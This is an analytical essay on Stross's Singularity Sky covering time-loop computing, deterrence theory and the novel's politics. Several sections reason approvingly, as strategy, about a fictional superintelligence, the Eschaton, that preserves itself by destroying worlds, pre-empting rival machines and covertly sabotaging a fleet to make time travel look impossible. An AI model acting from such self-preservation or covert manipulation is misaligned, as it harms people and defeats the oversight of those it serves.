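Aaronson and Watrous's *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (2008) describes how to use this rule for a search. In a small version, there are eight candidates, numbered 0 to 7, and only 5 is right. The machine receives one candidate from the loop and checks it. If the candidate is right, the machine sends it back unchanged. Otherwise, it sends back the next number, with 0 following 7.

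Deutsch's condition requires each candidate to come out of the loop exactly as often as the machine sends it in. The table shows the consequences.

| Candidate | What the machine sends back | What it must receive to send this candidate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right) | 5 | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | Nothing | 0 |
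| 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The machine would send candidate 6 only if it received 5 and found it wrong. Since 5 is right, 6 has probability zero. Candidate 7 can come only from 6, so its probability is also zero, and the same reasoning rules out 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. The probabilities must add up to one, so 5 has probability one. The machine therefore receives the right answer, checks it once and sends it back.

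If none of the eight were right, the machine would receive one of the wrong candidates, each with a probability of one eighth, and its user could conclude that no solution exists. If several were right, the machine would receive one of them.

The method needs only one check, however long the list is. A candidate of 300 binary digits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the machine tests only the one it receives. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, compare this to a traveller who dictates Shakespeare's plays to Shakespeare from a modern edition, a story that is consistent even though nobody ever composed the plays.

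### Why the computer cannot simply send its answer back

Aaronson and Watrous count only computers that finish their work inside the time loop in polynomial time, so that any advantage comes from the requirement that the loop be consistent. They give two objections to the common idea that a computer with a time machine could run for any length of time and then send the answer back to the moment it started. The user might react to the answer by changing the question, which brings back the grandfather paradox. And a calculation that takes 10<sup>1000</sup> years is hardly practical even if its result arrives early, because somebody still has to keep the computer running for all that time.

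*Computers with closed timelike curves can solve hard problems*, by the physicist Todd Brun, describes a program that finds a factor of a very large number. The program first checks for a message from the future. If the message contains a factor, the program sends the same factor back in time and stops. If not, it tries every possible factor until it finds one, then sends that back. But then the message would have contained a factor at the start, which is a contradiction. The only consistent outcome is that the factor is there from the beginning and the search never runs.

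Brun saw a weakness in this. If the search would outlast the computer, or the universe, the program would never send a message, and an empty message would involve no contradiction. He fixed this by having the program repeatedly split the range of possible factors in half until each piece was short enough to search quickly, with a message from the future available at every stage.

### How much could such a machine solve?

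Aaronson and Watrous showed that, under Deutsch's condition, a computer with a closed timelike curve of limited size can solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. This holds for both classical and quantum computers.

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. One example is whether White can force a win within *n*² moves from a given position on an *n*-by-*n* Go board. A computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, which takes little memory but a very long time. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can test every candidate solution in turn in the same way. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE also includes much harder problems, though nobody has proved this.

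Aaronson and Watrous use a construction by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow to show that a loop can solve every problem in PSPACE. The loop carries a snapshot of an ordinary computer's memory partway through a long calculation, and one extra digit for the answer. The machine in the loop has little to do. If the calculation hasn't finished, it advances the snapshot by one step. If it has, the machine sets the extra digit to 1 for yes or 0 for no and returns to the first snapshot.

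One example is a calculation that passes through four snapshots, A, B, C and D, and ends in yes. If the loop carried snapshot A with the wrong digit, 0, the machine would turn A0 into B0, then C0 and D0 on later passes. D0 is the end of the calculation, so the machine would correct the digit and produce A1. A1 then leads to B1, C1, D1 and back to A1, and the digit never returns to 0. A state that the machine leaves and never returns to cannot keep any probability, just as candidate 6 could not. Deutsch's condition therefore gives A1, B1, C1 and D1 a probability of one quarter each, so the extra digit is right whichever one the machine receives. A calculation with a trillion trillion steps works the same way, and the machine still performs only one of them.

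The theorem also sets an upper limit on the loop's power, since an ordinary computer with enough time can simulate the loop without much memory. It picks any starting value and applies the machine's rule until the values must have begun to repeat. In the search over eight candidates, eight rounds are more than enough to reach 5 from any starting value. The quantum case was harder because quantum states do not simply follow one another in a cycle, but Aaronson and Watrous found a way to compute their fixed points using polynomial memory too.

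These results make the rivalry motive stronger than the novels do. In 2006, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity complained in a comment that *Singularity Sky* uses time-travel circuits as a prop and never considers complexity in any depth. A machine with a loop could find the best strategy in any contest that was not too long and whose rules it could write down, and a machine without one probably could not keep up. If both machines had loops, neither would belong to a higher class than the other. The Eschaton might be older, larger and better informed than a newcomer, but it could not rely on being able to solve kinds of problems that the newcomer could not, and a quantum computer would not restore its lead. It would therefore be safest for the Eschaton to deal with such a competitor before anyone switches it on.

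This advantage has limits. A loop answers only precisely stated questions, so a machine using one to run a planet would still need an accurate description of the planet and of its own goals. And if ordinary computers could solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time, which nobody has ruled out, a loop would add little computing power and the Eschaton would have less reason to single out time travel.

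Moravec had conceded that infinite problems would remain out of reach. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini found that, under Deutsch's condition, a computer with a time loop of unlimited size could solve some of them, including the halting problem. This problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can answer it for every program.

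The loop in the construction carries a record of the program's first few steps. If the record shows the program stopping, the machine sends it back unchanged. If the record contains a mistake, the machine replaces it with a record of the first step alone. If the record is correct but the program is still running, the machine flips a coin to decide whether to cut the record to the first step or add one more step. For a program that stops, the only consistent result is the complete record. For a program that never stops, the machine receives a record of one step with probability one half, two steps with probability one quarter, and so on. So if the machine receives a correct record in which the program is still running, the program will never stop. This record is only two steps long on average.

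All of this depends on Deutsch's condition, which physicists have challenged. Charles Bennett and colleagues argued in 2009 that it breaks the usual rules for interpreting quantum states, so a machine given a randomly chosen question might not return the matching answer. Aaronson and colleagues replied that nearly every model of time travel has this difficulty. Another objection is that the condition might be met in an unhelpful way, for instance by a computer that never turns on. Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2011, which in effect keeps only the runs where the loop happens to close. Loops of limited size are probably weaker under this rule than under Deutsch's, but they can still solve every NP problem, so a rival would have much to gain from one.

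### Can anyone prevent the Eschaton from existing?

Self-preservation gives the Eschaton a reason to forbid time travel only if a change to the past could remove it, and that depends on how time travel works. Physicists and novelists have mainly used three models.

The Russian physicist Igor Novikov defended the view that there is a single, consistent history. Travellers can visit the past and take part in it, but whatever they do there has already happened. In Moravec's example, some accident, perhaps a breakdown of the time machine, would always stop someone who tried to prevent his own birth. Gavassino's model of a spaceship on a time loop gives this view some support. If Novikov is right, the Eschaton is safe, because it exists and so every attempt to prevent it has failed or will fail.

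A single consistent history cannot contain both the Eschaton and a successful plot to prevent its existence. The Eschaton's enforcement might decide how a plot fails, and a star that explodes over a rebel planet could be the accident that saves the Eschaton. But if it had issued no edict and sent no agents, something else would have gone wrong for the saboteurs, so its existence would not depend on the edict.

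On the second view, history branches. A traveller who changes the past starts a new branch, and the old one continues without him. Deutsch understood his own condition this way, using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which many versions of history exist side by side. Saboteurs who stopped the Eschaton's creation would end up in a branch where it never existed. The Eschaton would carry on as before in the branch they left, so it would have nothing to fear for itself, though it might still wish to protect its counterparts in other branches.

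Some readers think Stross had this in mind. A member of the science fiction reading group FACT suggested that the Eschaton tries to make every branch lead to the same result and does not care which one becomes real. Others in the group doubted that the novels contain branches until somebody recalled the phrase "in this timeline". The phrase is weak evidence for branches, because a character could also use it about a history that had replaced an earlier one.

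On the third view, there is one history at a time, and a change to the past overwrites everything that followed. Preventing the Eschaton from arising would erase it, the new worlds of the nine billion people, and everyone who has lived on them since. This is the only one of the three views on which the edict protects the Eschaton's existence. It also fits the novels best. The New Republic's admirals expect to undo a defeat, and the Eschaton limited how far back in time it sent its settlers so that news of them wouldn't reach Earth too soon. It wouldn't have needed that precaution if its own past were secure.

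The third view logically requires a further kind of time. If one history *replaces* another, it must come after it, but both cover the same years. The histories must therefore follow each other in what Aaronson and colleagues call "meta-time" when they criticise the naive picture of time-loop computers. No known physics includes meta-time.

The rivalry motive does not depend on which view of time travel is correct, so an Eschaton that did not know would still have a good reason to stop others from using time loops. Brun's program assumes a single consistent history, but he argued that it would also run in branching worlds, because nothing in its operation is contradictory. If history can be overwritten, the search over eight candidates works by brute force. Each wrong answer produces a new history in which the machine receives the next candidate, until it receives 5 and history stops changing.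 The user remembers only the last of these histories.

### Niven's argument

The American science fiction writer Larry Niven argued in a 1971 essay that if a universe allows people to travel into the past and change it, no one in that universe will invent a time machine. As long as time machines exist, somebody will eventually use one, and each change to the past produces a new history with different inventors, wars and accidents. Sooner or later, a change happens to produce a history in which nobody ever invents a time machine. That history lasts because nobody in it can go back and change it.

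Suppose that each new history has only a one in a hundred chance of containing no time machine. After 100 changes, the chance that time machines still exist is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. After 500 changes it is 0.7 per cent, and after 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. The mathematics is the same as in the search over eight candidates. A history without time machines corresponds to number 5, since it leads only to itself, while all the others lead somewhere else. Moravec also made this connection, describing the inverter circuit that fails to turn on as Niven's law on a small scale.

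A history without time machines needs no guard to last. The Eschaton tries to preserve a history that has them, which could work if it were their only owner, never disturbed its own past, and stopped everyone else from disturbing it. But it would have to succeed every time, because a single fleet that slipped past could erase the Eschaton and leave nobody to punish the crew. If the Eschaton stopped 999 of every 1,000 serious attempts, it would have only about an even chance of surviving 700 of them. With hundreds of inhabited worlds and thousands of years to protect, it would have to stop nearly all attempts before they began.

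## How does the Eschaton enforce its rule?

The Eschaton tries to stop violations before they happen. It first issues a public warning, then sends human agents to interfere with people who ignore the warning. It destroys planets or stars only as a last resort.

### From the warning to the supernova

The Eschaton displays its edict on a monument on every colony, so nobody who breaks the rule can claim they had no chance to read it. In *Hall of Fame finalist review*, written for a society of libertarian science fiction readers, Grossberg (2024) counts this clear warning in the Eschaton's favour.

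The agents, such as Martin, work secretly and on a small scale. Their access makes them useful. For example, an engineer who upgrades a navy's drives can alter its software without the navy learning that the Eschaton has noticed its plans.

According to Fourmilab, the Eschaton uses fast-moving objects against single planets and supernovas against whole groups of worlds doing something that might spread. The objects don't have to be large. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a thousand tonnes of rock carries about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, comparable to common estimates for the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The planet would also have almost no warning, since light from a launch one light year away would arrive less than four days before the rock.

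A supernova is much less precise. Astronomers usually estimate that an ordinary one would badly damage the ozone layer of a planet like Earth from a few tens of light years away. People on the star's own planets die almost at once, but the radiation takes thirty years to reach a world thirty light years away. People there can leave in time if they have enough ships, but they lose their home because of someone else's offence. Rachel fears that the New Republic will force many settled worlds to evacuate in this way.

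In *Singularity Sky*, the New Republic's fleet flies its forbidden route, but the Eschaton destroys no planet because it has found a quieter way to make the attempt fail. Reviewers make the punishment sound automatic. According to Strange Horizons, the Eschaton obliterated any planetary civilisation that even experimented with travel into the past. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (72)*, writes that the New Republic's plan will certainly devastate it.

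### The fleet's route to Rochard's World

When the colony reports an invasion, the capital needs time to assemble a fleet, and the Festival can use that time to establish itself. The admirals therefore plan to use time travel. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written guide to storytelling devices, the fleet should arrive just after the colony sent its news, so that help appears to the senders to come immediately. Black Gate's reviewer says the aim is to attack before the Festival is ready.

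The ships jump some 4,000 years into the future and then loop back to a date before they left. Only the return breaks the Eschaton's rule, because the outward leg takes nobody into the past.

Suppose the colony sends its news on day 0, and the fleet leaves the capital on day 20 but reaches Rochard's World on day 1, nineteen days before it set out. The novels also have faster-than-light communication, so somebody on Rochard's World could call the capital on day 1 and describe the battle. The admirals would learn the result before the fleet left, and could cancel the voyage if they had lost.

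The admirals chose a date that avoids the most obvious paradox. The fleet arrives after the colony has sent its news, so the navy still has its reason to sail. But the fleet also arrives before it leaves, which breaks the edict, because the edict forbids causality violation even when no contradiction follows. Fourmilab's reviewer describes the mission as "skating on the very edge" of the prohibition, and an admiral might well have hoped that it stayed within the rule.

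The manoeuvre also threatens the Eschaton more than a gain of nineteen days would suggest. To return from 4,000 years in the future, the fleet has to travel 4,000 years into the past. If the ships could make that trip starting from the early twenty-third century, they would emerge around 1800 BC, long before anybody built a computer.

### Sixteen microseconds

The fleet completes its detour through time, but Martin's 16-microsecond error in the drive code makes it reach Rochard's World slightly later than the admirals intended, and the Festival's defences destroy it.

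Stross invented the drives, so he can give the error whatever effect the plot needs, but some arithmetic makes the idea plausible. A clock that loses 16 microseconds every second loses about 23 days over 4,000 years. If the return leg in the example fell short by that much, the fleet would arrive on day 24 instead of day 1. That is four days after it left the capital, so it would not have broken the Eschaton's rule.

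Rachel pursues the same end more openly and without knowing what Martin is doing. The New Republic bought advanced technology from Earth, and according to Fourmilab, the terms of sale entitle her to check how the navy uses it. In a passage from the novel on Goodreads, such a monitor must assure "the civilized worlds" that the New Republic makes no "gratuitous use of time travel as a weapon of mass destruction." The monitor watches both sides, including the Festival.

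Rachel has little power behind her. According to TV Tropes, the United Nations has scores of agents who enforce the Eschaton's law, and some prestige on backward worlds that associate it with the old Earth. But in a passage quoted in Kara.Reviews' *Review of Singularity Sky*, Martin explains that the organisation has no foreign policy and mostly does nothing. Rachel can inspect, report and argue, but the United Nations has no navy to use against the admirals if they ignore her.

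### The edict as a deterrent

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by making them fear its consequences. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the modern theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), with nuclear weapons in mind. In his account, even the threat of a terrible punishment works only if people know what is forbidden, expect to be caught and punished if they do it, and expect to be left alone if they don't.

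The edict draws a clear line by banning every causality violation. Schelling observed that enemies in a war can settle on "no gas" more easily than on "some gas", because any limited use leads to arguments about how much, where and against whom. A total ban on causality violations has the same advantage over a ban on dangerous ones, which may be another reason the edict makes no exception for time machines that could never reach the Eschaton's origin. The only vague part is the phrase "historic light cone", since few people could work out exactly where it ends.

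Detection is harder, because the warships' voyage looks like any other until they turn back in time. If the Eschaton waits for proof, it may be too late to act, so it has to find out what people intend. The New Republic unwittingly helps by depending on foreign technology, which brings engineers like Martin into its dockyards and gives Rachel her right to inspect.

The Eschaton has little trouble making its threat credible. Schelling worried that a nuclear power would hesitate to carry out a threat if doing so invited its own destruction, and that its enemies would know this. The Eschaton doesn't have this problem, because nobody in the New Republic can retaliate against it. It has destroyed worlds before, with no more remorse, in Fourmilab's comparison, than people feel for the yeast they kill in baking bread. It also benefits directly from each punishment, because the offenders are removed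 along with their equipment and knowledge.

However, such severe punishments can backfire. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Similarly, a government that has sent a single message into the past and expects its planet to be destroyed has little reason to stop there. Its best chance of survival may be to go back and prevent the Eschaton from existing. The Eschaton does reserve supernovas for offences that might spread, but the lesser punishment, a rock moving at nearly the speed of light, does little to weaken this incentive.

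Schelling also stressed that every deterrent threat contains a promise. A guard who shouts "one more step and I shoot" will stop an intruder only if the intruder believes that the guard won't shoot him for standing still. The Eschaton has a good record of keeping this promise. It has never added a second law, and it left the New Republic alone for generations. Kara.Reviews calls it "capricious", but people would have little reason to obey a truly capricious enforcer, since obedience would not make them safe. People who obey the Eschaton can count on safety unless they live near somebody who disobeys.

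### How neighbours become police

A supernova can ruin obedient worlds as well as guilty ones, so each world has a reason to watch the others. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Collective Sanctions* (2003) that an authority may punish a group because its members can identify and control wrongdoers more easily than the authority can. Medieval England did this through frankpledge, which put men into groups of about ten and fined the whole group if it failed to produce a member accused of a crime.

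Suppose a planet of a billion people lies near a state that has a one in a thousand chance of provoking a supernova, and that an inspector could halve the risk. If nobody could evacuate in time, the inspector would save 500,000 lives on average, which would justify a large budget for salaries and travel. If the Eschaton punished only the guilty, the planet would have no selfish reason to send the inspector.

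Every world in range benefits from the inspector, whoever pays, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the others. The usual solution is a shared organisation, and the United Nations seems to fill that role. Earth has another reason to take part, because it supplied the New Republic's technology and the Eschaton might hold it responsible.

Levinson's argument works only if members of a group can influence each other, but the people with the most to lose often have the least influence. Ordinary subjects of the New Republic cannot see the navy's plans or dismiss its admirals, and they would die because of a decision they had never heard about. People on neighbouring worlds can send inspectors, but if inspection fails they may be tempted to attack first.

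Collective punishment also helps murderers avoid blame. When a star explodes, as Moscow's did in *Iron Sunrise*, survivors can't tell from the explosion who caused it. Because the Eschaton punishes people this way, they might blame the wrong party.

### Making time travel look impossible

A supernova at the capital would not have stopped the fleet, because the ships would already have left and the radiation would have taken forty years to reach Rochard's World. Martin's error prevents the violation, requires only an engineer's services, and leaves every planet intact. It does put the crews in more danger, since they go into battle against an enemy that has had longer to prepare. The Eschaton may have chosen sabotage out of mercy, but an entirely selfish machine would also have had good reason to choose it.

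In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which makes people fear what will happen to them afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which convinces them that their attempt will fail. The monuments deter by punishment. However, anybody who reads one can infer that time travel works, because there would be no need to forbid something impossible. An admiral who learns that a superintelligence has forbidden time travel, and that the United Nations has sent an inspector to look for it, also has good evidence that it would make a formidable weapon.

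Martin's sabotage makes time travel look impossible rather than forbidden. If navigators do everything correctly and still arrive late, they may decide that nature does not allow an early arrival, much as Hawking proposed. People may look for a way around a ban, but if they think time travel is impossible, they will probably spend their money on something else and have no reason to look for a saboteur.

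The computer worm Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is a real example of the method. It changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that its planners wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. After the discovery, Iran knew it had an enemy to guard against.

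The Eschaton runs the same risk of exposure. Even if it quietly stops every attempt, people may begin to doubt that it still enforces the edict, because they never see it do so. It also can't be sure that the New Republic drew the intended conclusion. The Festival destroyed the fleet soon after it arrived, so the senior officers who escaped could blame the enemy's weapons and never ask why the fleet had arrived late. Another navy, with its own engineers and software, might try the route and find that it works.

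### Why the admirals tested the rule

A clear limit can encourage people to go right up to it. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described a child who, told not to go into the water, sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No step seems to deserve punishment if the one before it did not. The New Republic similarly times its arrival for shortly after the colony sent its news, which looks minor compared with a voyage to the twenty-first century, though the ships need the same ability for both.

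The admirals also seemed certain to lose their colony unless they did something unusual, because the Festival was already taking it apart. Punishment by the Eschaton was only a possibility, and they could hope it would not notice. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who reviewed research on deterrence in 2013, concluded that the certainty of being caught discourages crime much more than the severity of the sentence. The threat of a supernova may therefore do little to deter an officer who expects to escape punishment.

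Secrecy made the gamble easier. As Grossberg points out, only a few people realised that the scheme could cause a wider disaster. The navy had good military reasons to hide its route from the enemy, but this also hid the danger from almost everyone who would have objected.

The admirals had already misjudged the Festival by treating it as a human government with human aims. In a passage quoted by Kara.Reviews, a character tells them they might as well declare war on sleep. Another speaker in the novel, quoted on Goodreads, blames a culture that has been stable for too long, whose people try to "fit everything into their preconceived dogmas." Officers who thought this way could easily have taken the Eschaton for a distant great power that would overlook a minor offence.

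Nobody in command was likely to correct them. Admiral Kurtz, the fleet's nominal commander, has dementia and believes he is pregnant with an elephant. Captain Mirsky, a former instructor at the naval college, tried to warn the Admiralty about self-replicating weapons like the Festival's, and believes he lost his promotion to admiral as a result. Stross based the campaign on the Russian Baltic Fleet's voyage to defeat at Tsushima in 1905, as he explained in the discussion that Lebkowsky introduced.

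## Why does the New Republic forbid technology, and what happens when the ban fails?

The New Republic forbids most technology so that everyone keeps a fixed place in society. Its first settlers came mainly from Eastern Europe, where people remembered the economic collapse that followed the fall of communism. In Russia, prices rose about twenty-six-fold in 1992, and men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Only the oldest settlers could have lived through this, but it left many settlers afraid of sudden change.

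The Eschaton's cornucopia machines could make bread, shoes and more machines, which threatened to leave bakers, shoemakers and factories with nothing to sell. After a civil war, the winning side destroyed the last of these machines and imposed a feudal order with Victorian manners, in which each person was born into a position and could count on keeping it.

Paul Lucas gives a less generous explanation in Strange Horizons. He argues that the rulers keep power by controlling the goods people need every day, and that a machine able to supply those goods would end their control. The two explanations are compatible, since a state that promises everyone a place also has to decide who gets which one. According to Fourmilab, the rulers exempt themselves from the limits they set for others, importing starships and faster-than-light communications from Earth to run their small empire and put down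 revolts.

The ban is enforced by the Curator's Office, a secret police force whose job is to preserve the society in an old form. It watches ideas as closely as machines. According to William Stoddard's review in Black Gate, it calls the Earth doctrine that tax is a kind of extortion "nonsense verging on sedition". It also watches the navy, and the attendant who looks after the senile Admiral Kurtz is one of its senior officers. Vassily Muller, the young policeman who has Martin arrested, is the son of the revolutionary Burya Rubenstein and has worked hard to live this down.

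The settlers came from a region where governments had used such methods. In 1983, Romania's communist government made people register their typewriters with the police and provide type samples so that it could trace anonymous leaflets.

### The conservatism Stross had in mind

In the 2003 discussion that Lebkowsky introduced, Stross connected the New Republic with Leo Strauss (1899–1973), a German-born political philosopher who taught at the University of Chicago. By Stross's account, followers of Strauss believe that most people are worth little and exist to be led by philosophers. They think people with ability but less insight should become "gentlemen", patriots ready to fight for a rigid hierarchy. They consider a society that treats people as equals decadent, because comfort and opportunity remove the urge to strive for glory. Stross called himself a child of the Enlightenment and said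 that this philosophy fascinated him and gave him the creeps. He suggested that the state's name might echo Plato's *Republic*, which Strauss admired, though Stross had not consciously planned this.

Scholars dispute this reading of Strauss. The Canadian political theorist Shadia Drury argued something close to it in *The Political Ideas of Leo Strauss* (1988), claiming that he wanted a wise elite to rule by deceiving everyone else. Catherine and Michael Zuckert replied in *The Truth about Leo Strauss* (2006) that he supported liberal democracy and that his critics mistake his accounts of ancient authors for his own opinions. Strauss described himself and those who thought like him as "friends and allies of democracy", though not its flatterers. His critics point to a 1933 letter in which he wrote that only the principles of the right, which he listed as fascist, authoritarian and imperial,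 could support a protest against Hitler.

Stross was speaking in the year of the Iraq war, when newspapers ran many articles about Strauss's supposed influence on the American officials who had planned it. Stross's criticism of the New Republic does not depend on whether he understood Strauss correctly. In the novel he attacks the belief that some people are born to rule others, and tsarist Russia is a clearer example of that belief than anything Strauss wrote.

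### The voyage to Tsushima

The plot of the naval campaign also comes from Tsarist Russia. In February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian squadron at Port Arthur, a base Russia leased on the Chinese coast. The Russian government sent its Baltic Fleet to relieve the base, a journey of about 18,000 miles around Africa and Asia. Many of the sailors were raw recruits, and most of the ships were so new that this was in effect their trial run. In October 1904, in the North Sea, the crews mistook some British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, which nearly brought Britain into the war. Port Arthur surrendered in January 1905, while the fleet was at Madagascar, but the ships sailed on. In May the Japanese navy sank or captured most of them in the Tsushima Strait. The battle killed more than 4,000 Russians and 117 Japanese.

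In his 2013 blog post on the novel, Stross called the Russian Baltic Fleet's voyage "the most barkingly insane naval expedition of recent history". The New Republic's fleet repeats much of it, including a mistaken attack on civilian ships. The voyage also helps explain the admirals' interest in time travel, which could keep a fleet from arriving too late. The Baltic Fleet took seven months to reach the war, and the base it was meant to save fell before it was halfway there.

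Stoddard observes that a modest difference in technology decided the battle of Tsushima, and that the difference between the New Republic and the Festival is far greater. A few of the Festival's automated warships, the Bouncers, meet the New Republic's fleet and release self-copying robots that eat its ships. The fleet's gunners destroy one Bouncer. Lucas thinks the defeat is too easy. He argues that microscopic machines have much in common with microbes, and that a navy expecting them could have tried electrified hulls, lasers or disinfectant.

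Stross's first version of the story had a fleet but no proper enemy. He asked his friends in an Edinburgh pub in August 1997 for a threat the navy could not understand. One of them suggested the Edinburgh Festival Fringe, the arts festival that fills the city with mimes, jugglers and people in costume every August. Stross cut much of what he had written and started again with the Festival's arrival. He had just bought his first mobile phone, so he had phones fall from the sky.

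### What the Festival does to Rochard's World

The Festival exists to repair breaks in the galaxy's information networks. It crosses space in very light probes called starwisps, which take apart small bodies in the outer planetary system when they arrive and use the material to build whatever the visit requires. The Festival prefers to deal with other uploaded minds, but it accepts humans when there is nobody else.

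The telephones come next. According to Fred Moulton's 2004 review for a libertarian newsletter, a person who picks one up hears the words "Hello? Will you entertain us?" The Festival accepts even a folk tale in exchange for its goods, if it has not heard the tale before. It can copy a design with almost no effort, and a peasant loses nothing by telling a story, so anyone on Rochard's World who knows an old tale can suddenly have more than a duke.

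Rubenstein's request for a cornucopia machine is the most dangerous, because the machine can copy itself. If each machine made one copy a day, a single machine would become more than a million in twenty days. The police could stop this only by finding every machine in the first few days. They have even less time than that, because the Festival gives machines to other people who ask.

The government falls within days. Rubenstein's followers have advanced weapons by now, and the Festival destroys the local naval detachment that challenges it. While under fire, the governor, Duke Felix Politkovsky, asks the Festival to make him a boy again, with loyal animal companions and exciting adventures.

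Stoddard compares the machines to a genie that grants exactly what people ask for and does nothing to protect them from the results. Farms float through the air, and houses walk about on chicken legs. Some people turn themselves into something no longer human. The Festival's hangers-on do further damage. One group, the Mimes, whose data was corrupted by a solar flare, turn the people they meet into zombies. Other creatures eat people's bodies and fire their brains into space to be uploaded. The boy who was once the governor is found half dead on a hillside, badly burned by the radiation that saved him from the Mimes. He asks to leave with the Festival.

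Martin tells Vassily that the Festival has not attacked anyone and that people went a little crazy from a sudden overdose of change. Stross was harsher in 2003, speaking of "a lot of headaches and atrocities". The founders of the New Republic were right about the danger, but their ban left their descendants unprepared for it. People who had never owned a telephone had to learn within a week what they could safely ask for from a machine that could make anything.

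### A revolution nobody needed

Rubenstein calls his politics Marxism-Gilderism, after Karl Marx and George Gilder, an American writer who celebrates entrepreneurs and new technology. Its slogan is "from each according to his imagination, to each according to his need". His tract proves right about the ruling class, but his own committees fare no better than the rulers. The novel's narrator says that people with infinite wealth and knowledge "rapidly learned that they didn't need a government", and that this was true of both the revolutionaries and the peasants they wanted to lead.

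Rubenstein is slow to see this. Sister Stratagems the Seventh tells him that he is clinging to the traditions of old revolutions in the middle of a singularity. She is one of the Critics, a species that travels with the Festival and comments on the places it visits. Stross explained that even the radicals are products of their society and want to hold a revolution the way their great-grandfathers did. By the end, Rubenstein has a brain implant and has adopted more of the new technology than most people, but he has nobody to command.

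After the Festival leaves, senior officers from the lost flagship restore the emperor's authority in the city of Novy Petrograd. Stross said in 2003 that most of the population drifted back to what they knew, because the new technology was unreliable and could kill anyone who did not understand it. Others move to Plotsk, where Martin and Rachel's shop offers "access to tools and ideas".

Women had the most to lose from a return. In a 2012 undergraduate thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, *Gender, Class and Transhumanism in Charles Stross' Novel Singularity Sky*, Markus Öhman pointed out that only one woman from the New Republic has even a brief speaking part. He inferred that the upheaval gives women more freedom, though the novel never shows how. He also found that rank survives outside the aristocracy: the revolutionaries look up to whoever knows the doctrine best, and the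 Critics rank one another by knowledge. His main complaint was that Stross links wise women with witchcraft, a link people have long used to justify fearing and persecuting them. Sister Stratagems, for instance, travels in the walking hut of Baba Yaga, the witch of Russian folklore.

Stross did not expect the restoration to last. In 2010 he described a third novel he had decided not to write, *Space Pirates of KPMG*, set ten years later. By then the economic effects of the Festival's visit would have spread from Rochard's World to the whole New Republic, and the navy's unpaid crews would be turning to piracy.

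### A broad ban and a narrow one

The New Republic bans nearly everything invented since about 1900 to preserve its society, while the Eschaton bans only time travel, to preserve itself. The Eschaton's ban is much easier to enforce, mainly because few people want to break it. Almost everyone has a daily wish for things the New Republic forbids, such as a telephone, a cure for a sick child or a washing machine. Only a government with a navy has much use for sending a fleet back in time, and then only in an emergency.

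For the same reason, the Eschaton has fewer people to watch. It can concentrate on those who own starships, while the Curator's Office has to watch every household. The edict also forbids computers with time loops, and there the advantage is smaller because a laboratory is easier to hide than a navy.

The New Republic also depends on imported starship drives and has to admit foreigners such as Martin and Rachel along with them, whereas the Eschaton imports nothing from the people it polices.

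A ban also fails when somebody stronger ignores it. Japan is the best-known historical case. From the 1630s, its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, forbade their subjects to go abroad and confined the few remaining European traders to a small island at Nagasaki. These restrictions lasted more than two hundred years. In 1853 an American squadron steamed into Edo Bay and demanded trade, and fifteen years later the shogunate fell. The new government imported foreign technology as fast as it could, and within four decades its navy won the battle of Tsushima. The New Republic's ban likewise holds for generations against its own subjects but collapses within days of the Festival's arrival, whereas the Eschaton has so far met nobody who can overrule its ban on time travel.

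The New Republic's broad ban is safer in one respect than the Eschaton's ban on time travel, because most violations are survivable. The New Republic can survive a smuggled radio, and probably thousands of them, whereas a single fleet that reached the twenty-first century could erase the Eschaton. Only the cornucopia machine, which can copy itself, threatens the New Republic nearly as much. Its rulers could have banned that machine alone and used all their police to enforce the ban, and subjects with telephones and modern medicine would have had less to ask of the Festival. But such a society would have kept changing, which the founders wanted to prevent.

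### Does information want to be free?

Rachel explains the New Republic's defeat by saying that "information wants to be free". The phrase comes from Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to useful tools and books. He told a conference of computer hackers in 1984 that information wants to be free because the cost of spreading it keeps falling, but also wants to be expensive because it is so valuable to the people who need it. The Festival's business depends on both ideas, giving away designs that cost nothing to copy and offering anything in exchange for a story it has not heard.

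Rachel tells Vassily that Earth had spent forty years trying to persuade his leaders, and that the Festival "treats censorship as a malfunction and routes communications around it". She is adapting a remark that the internet activist John Gilmore made about computer networks in 1993. But her own account suggests that ending the censorship took overwhelming power. Forty years of persuasion changed nothing, and the censorship ended when the Festival dropped telephones on the planet and destroyed the warships that tried to stop it.

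She also argues that trying to suppress dangerous knowledge does more harm than the knowledge itself. She says people on Earth would rather live with a low rate of harm than with total surveillance and censorship. This preference is reasonable as long as the rate stays low, which depends on how much damage one person can do. A cornucopia machine can make weapons as easily as bread, and the novel shows far more of the damage on Rochard's World than of the peace on Earth.

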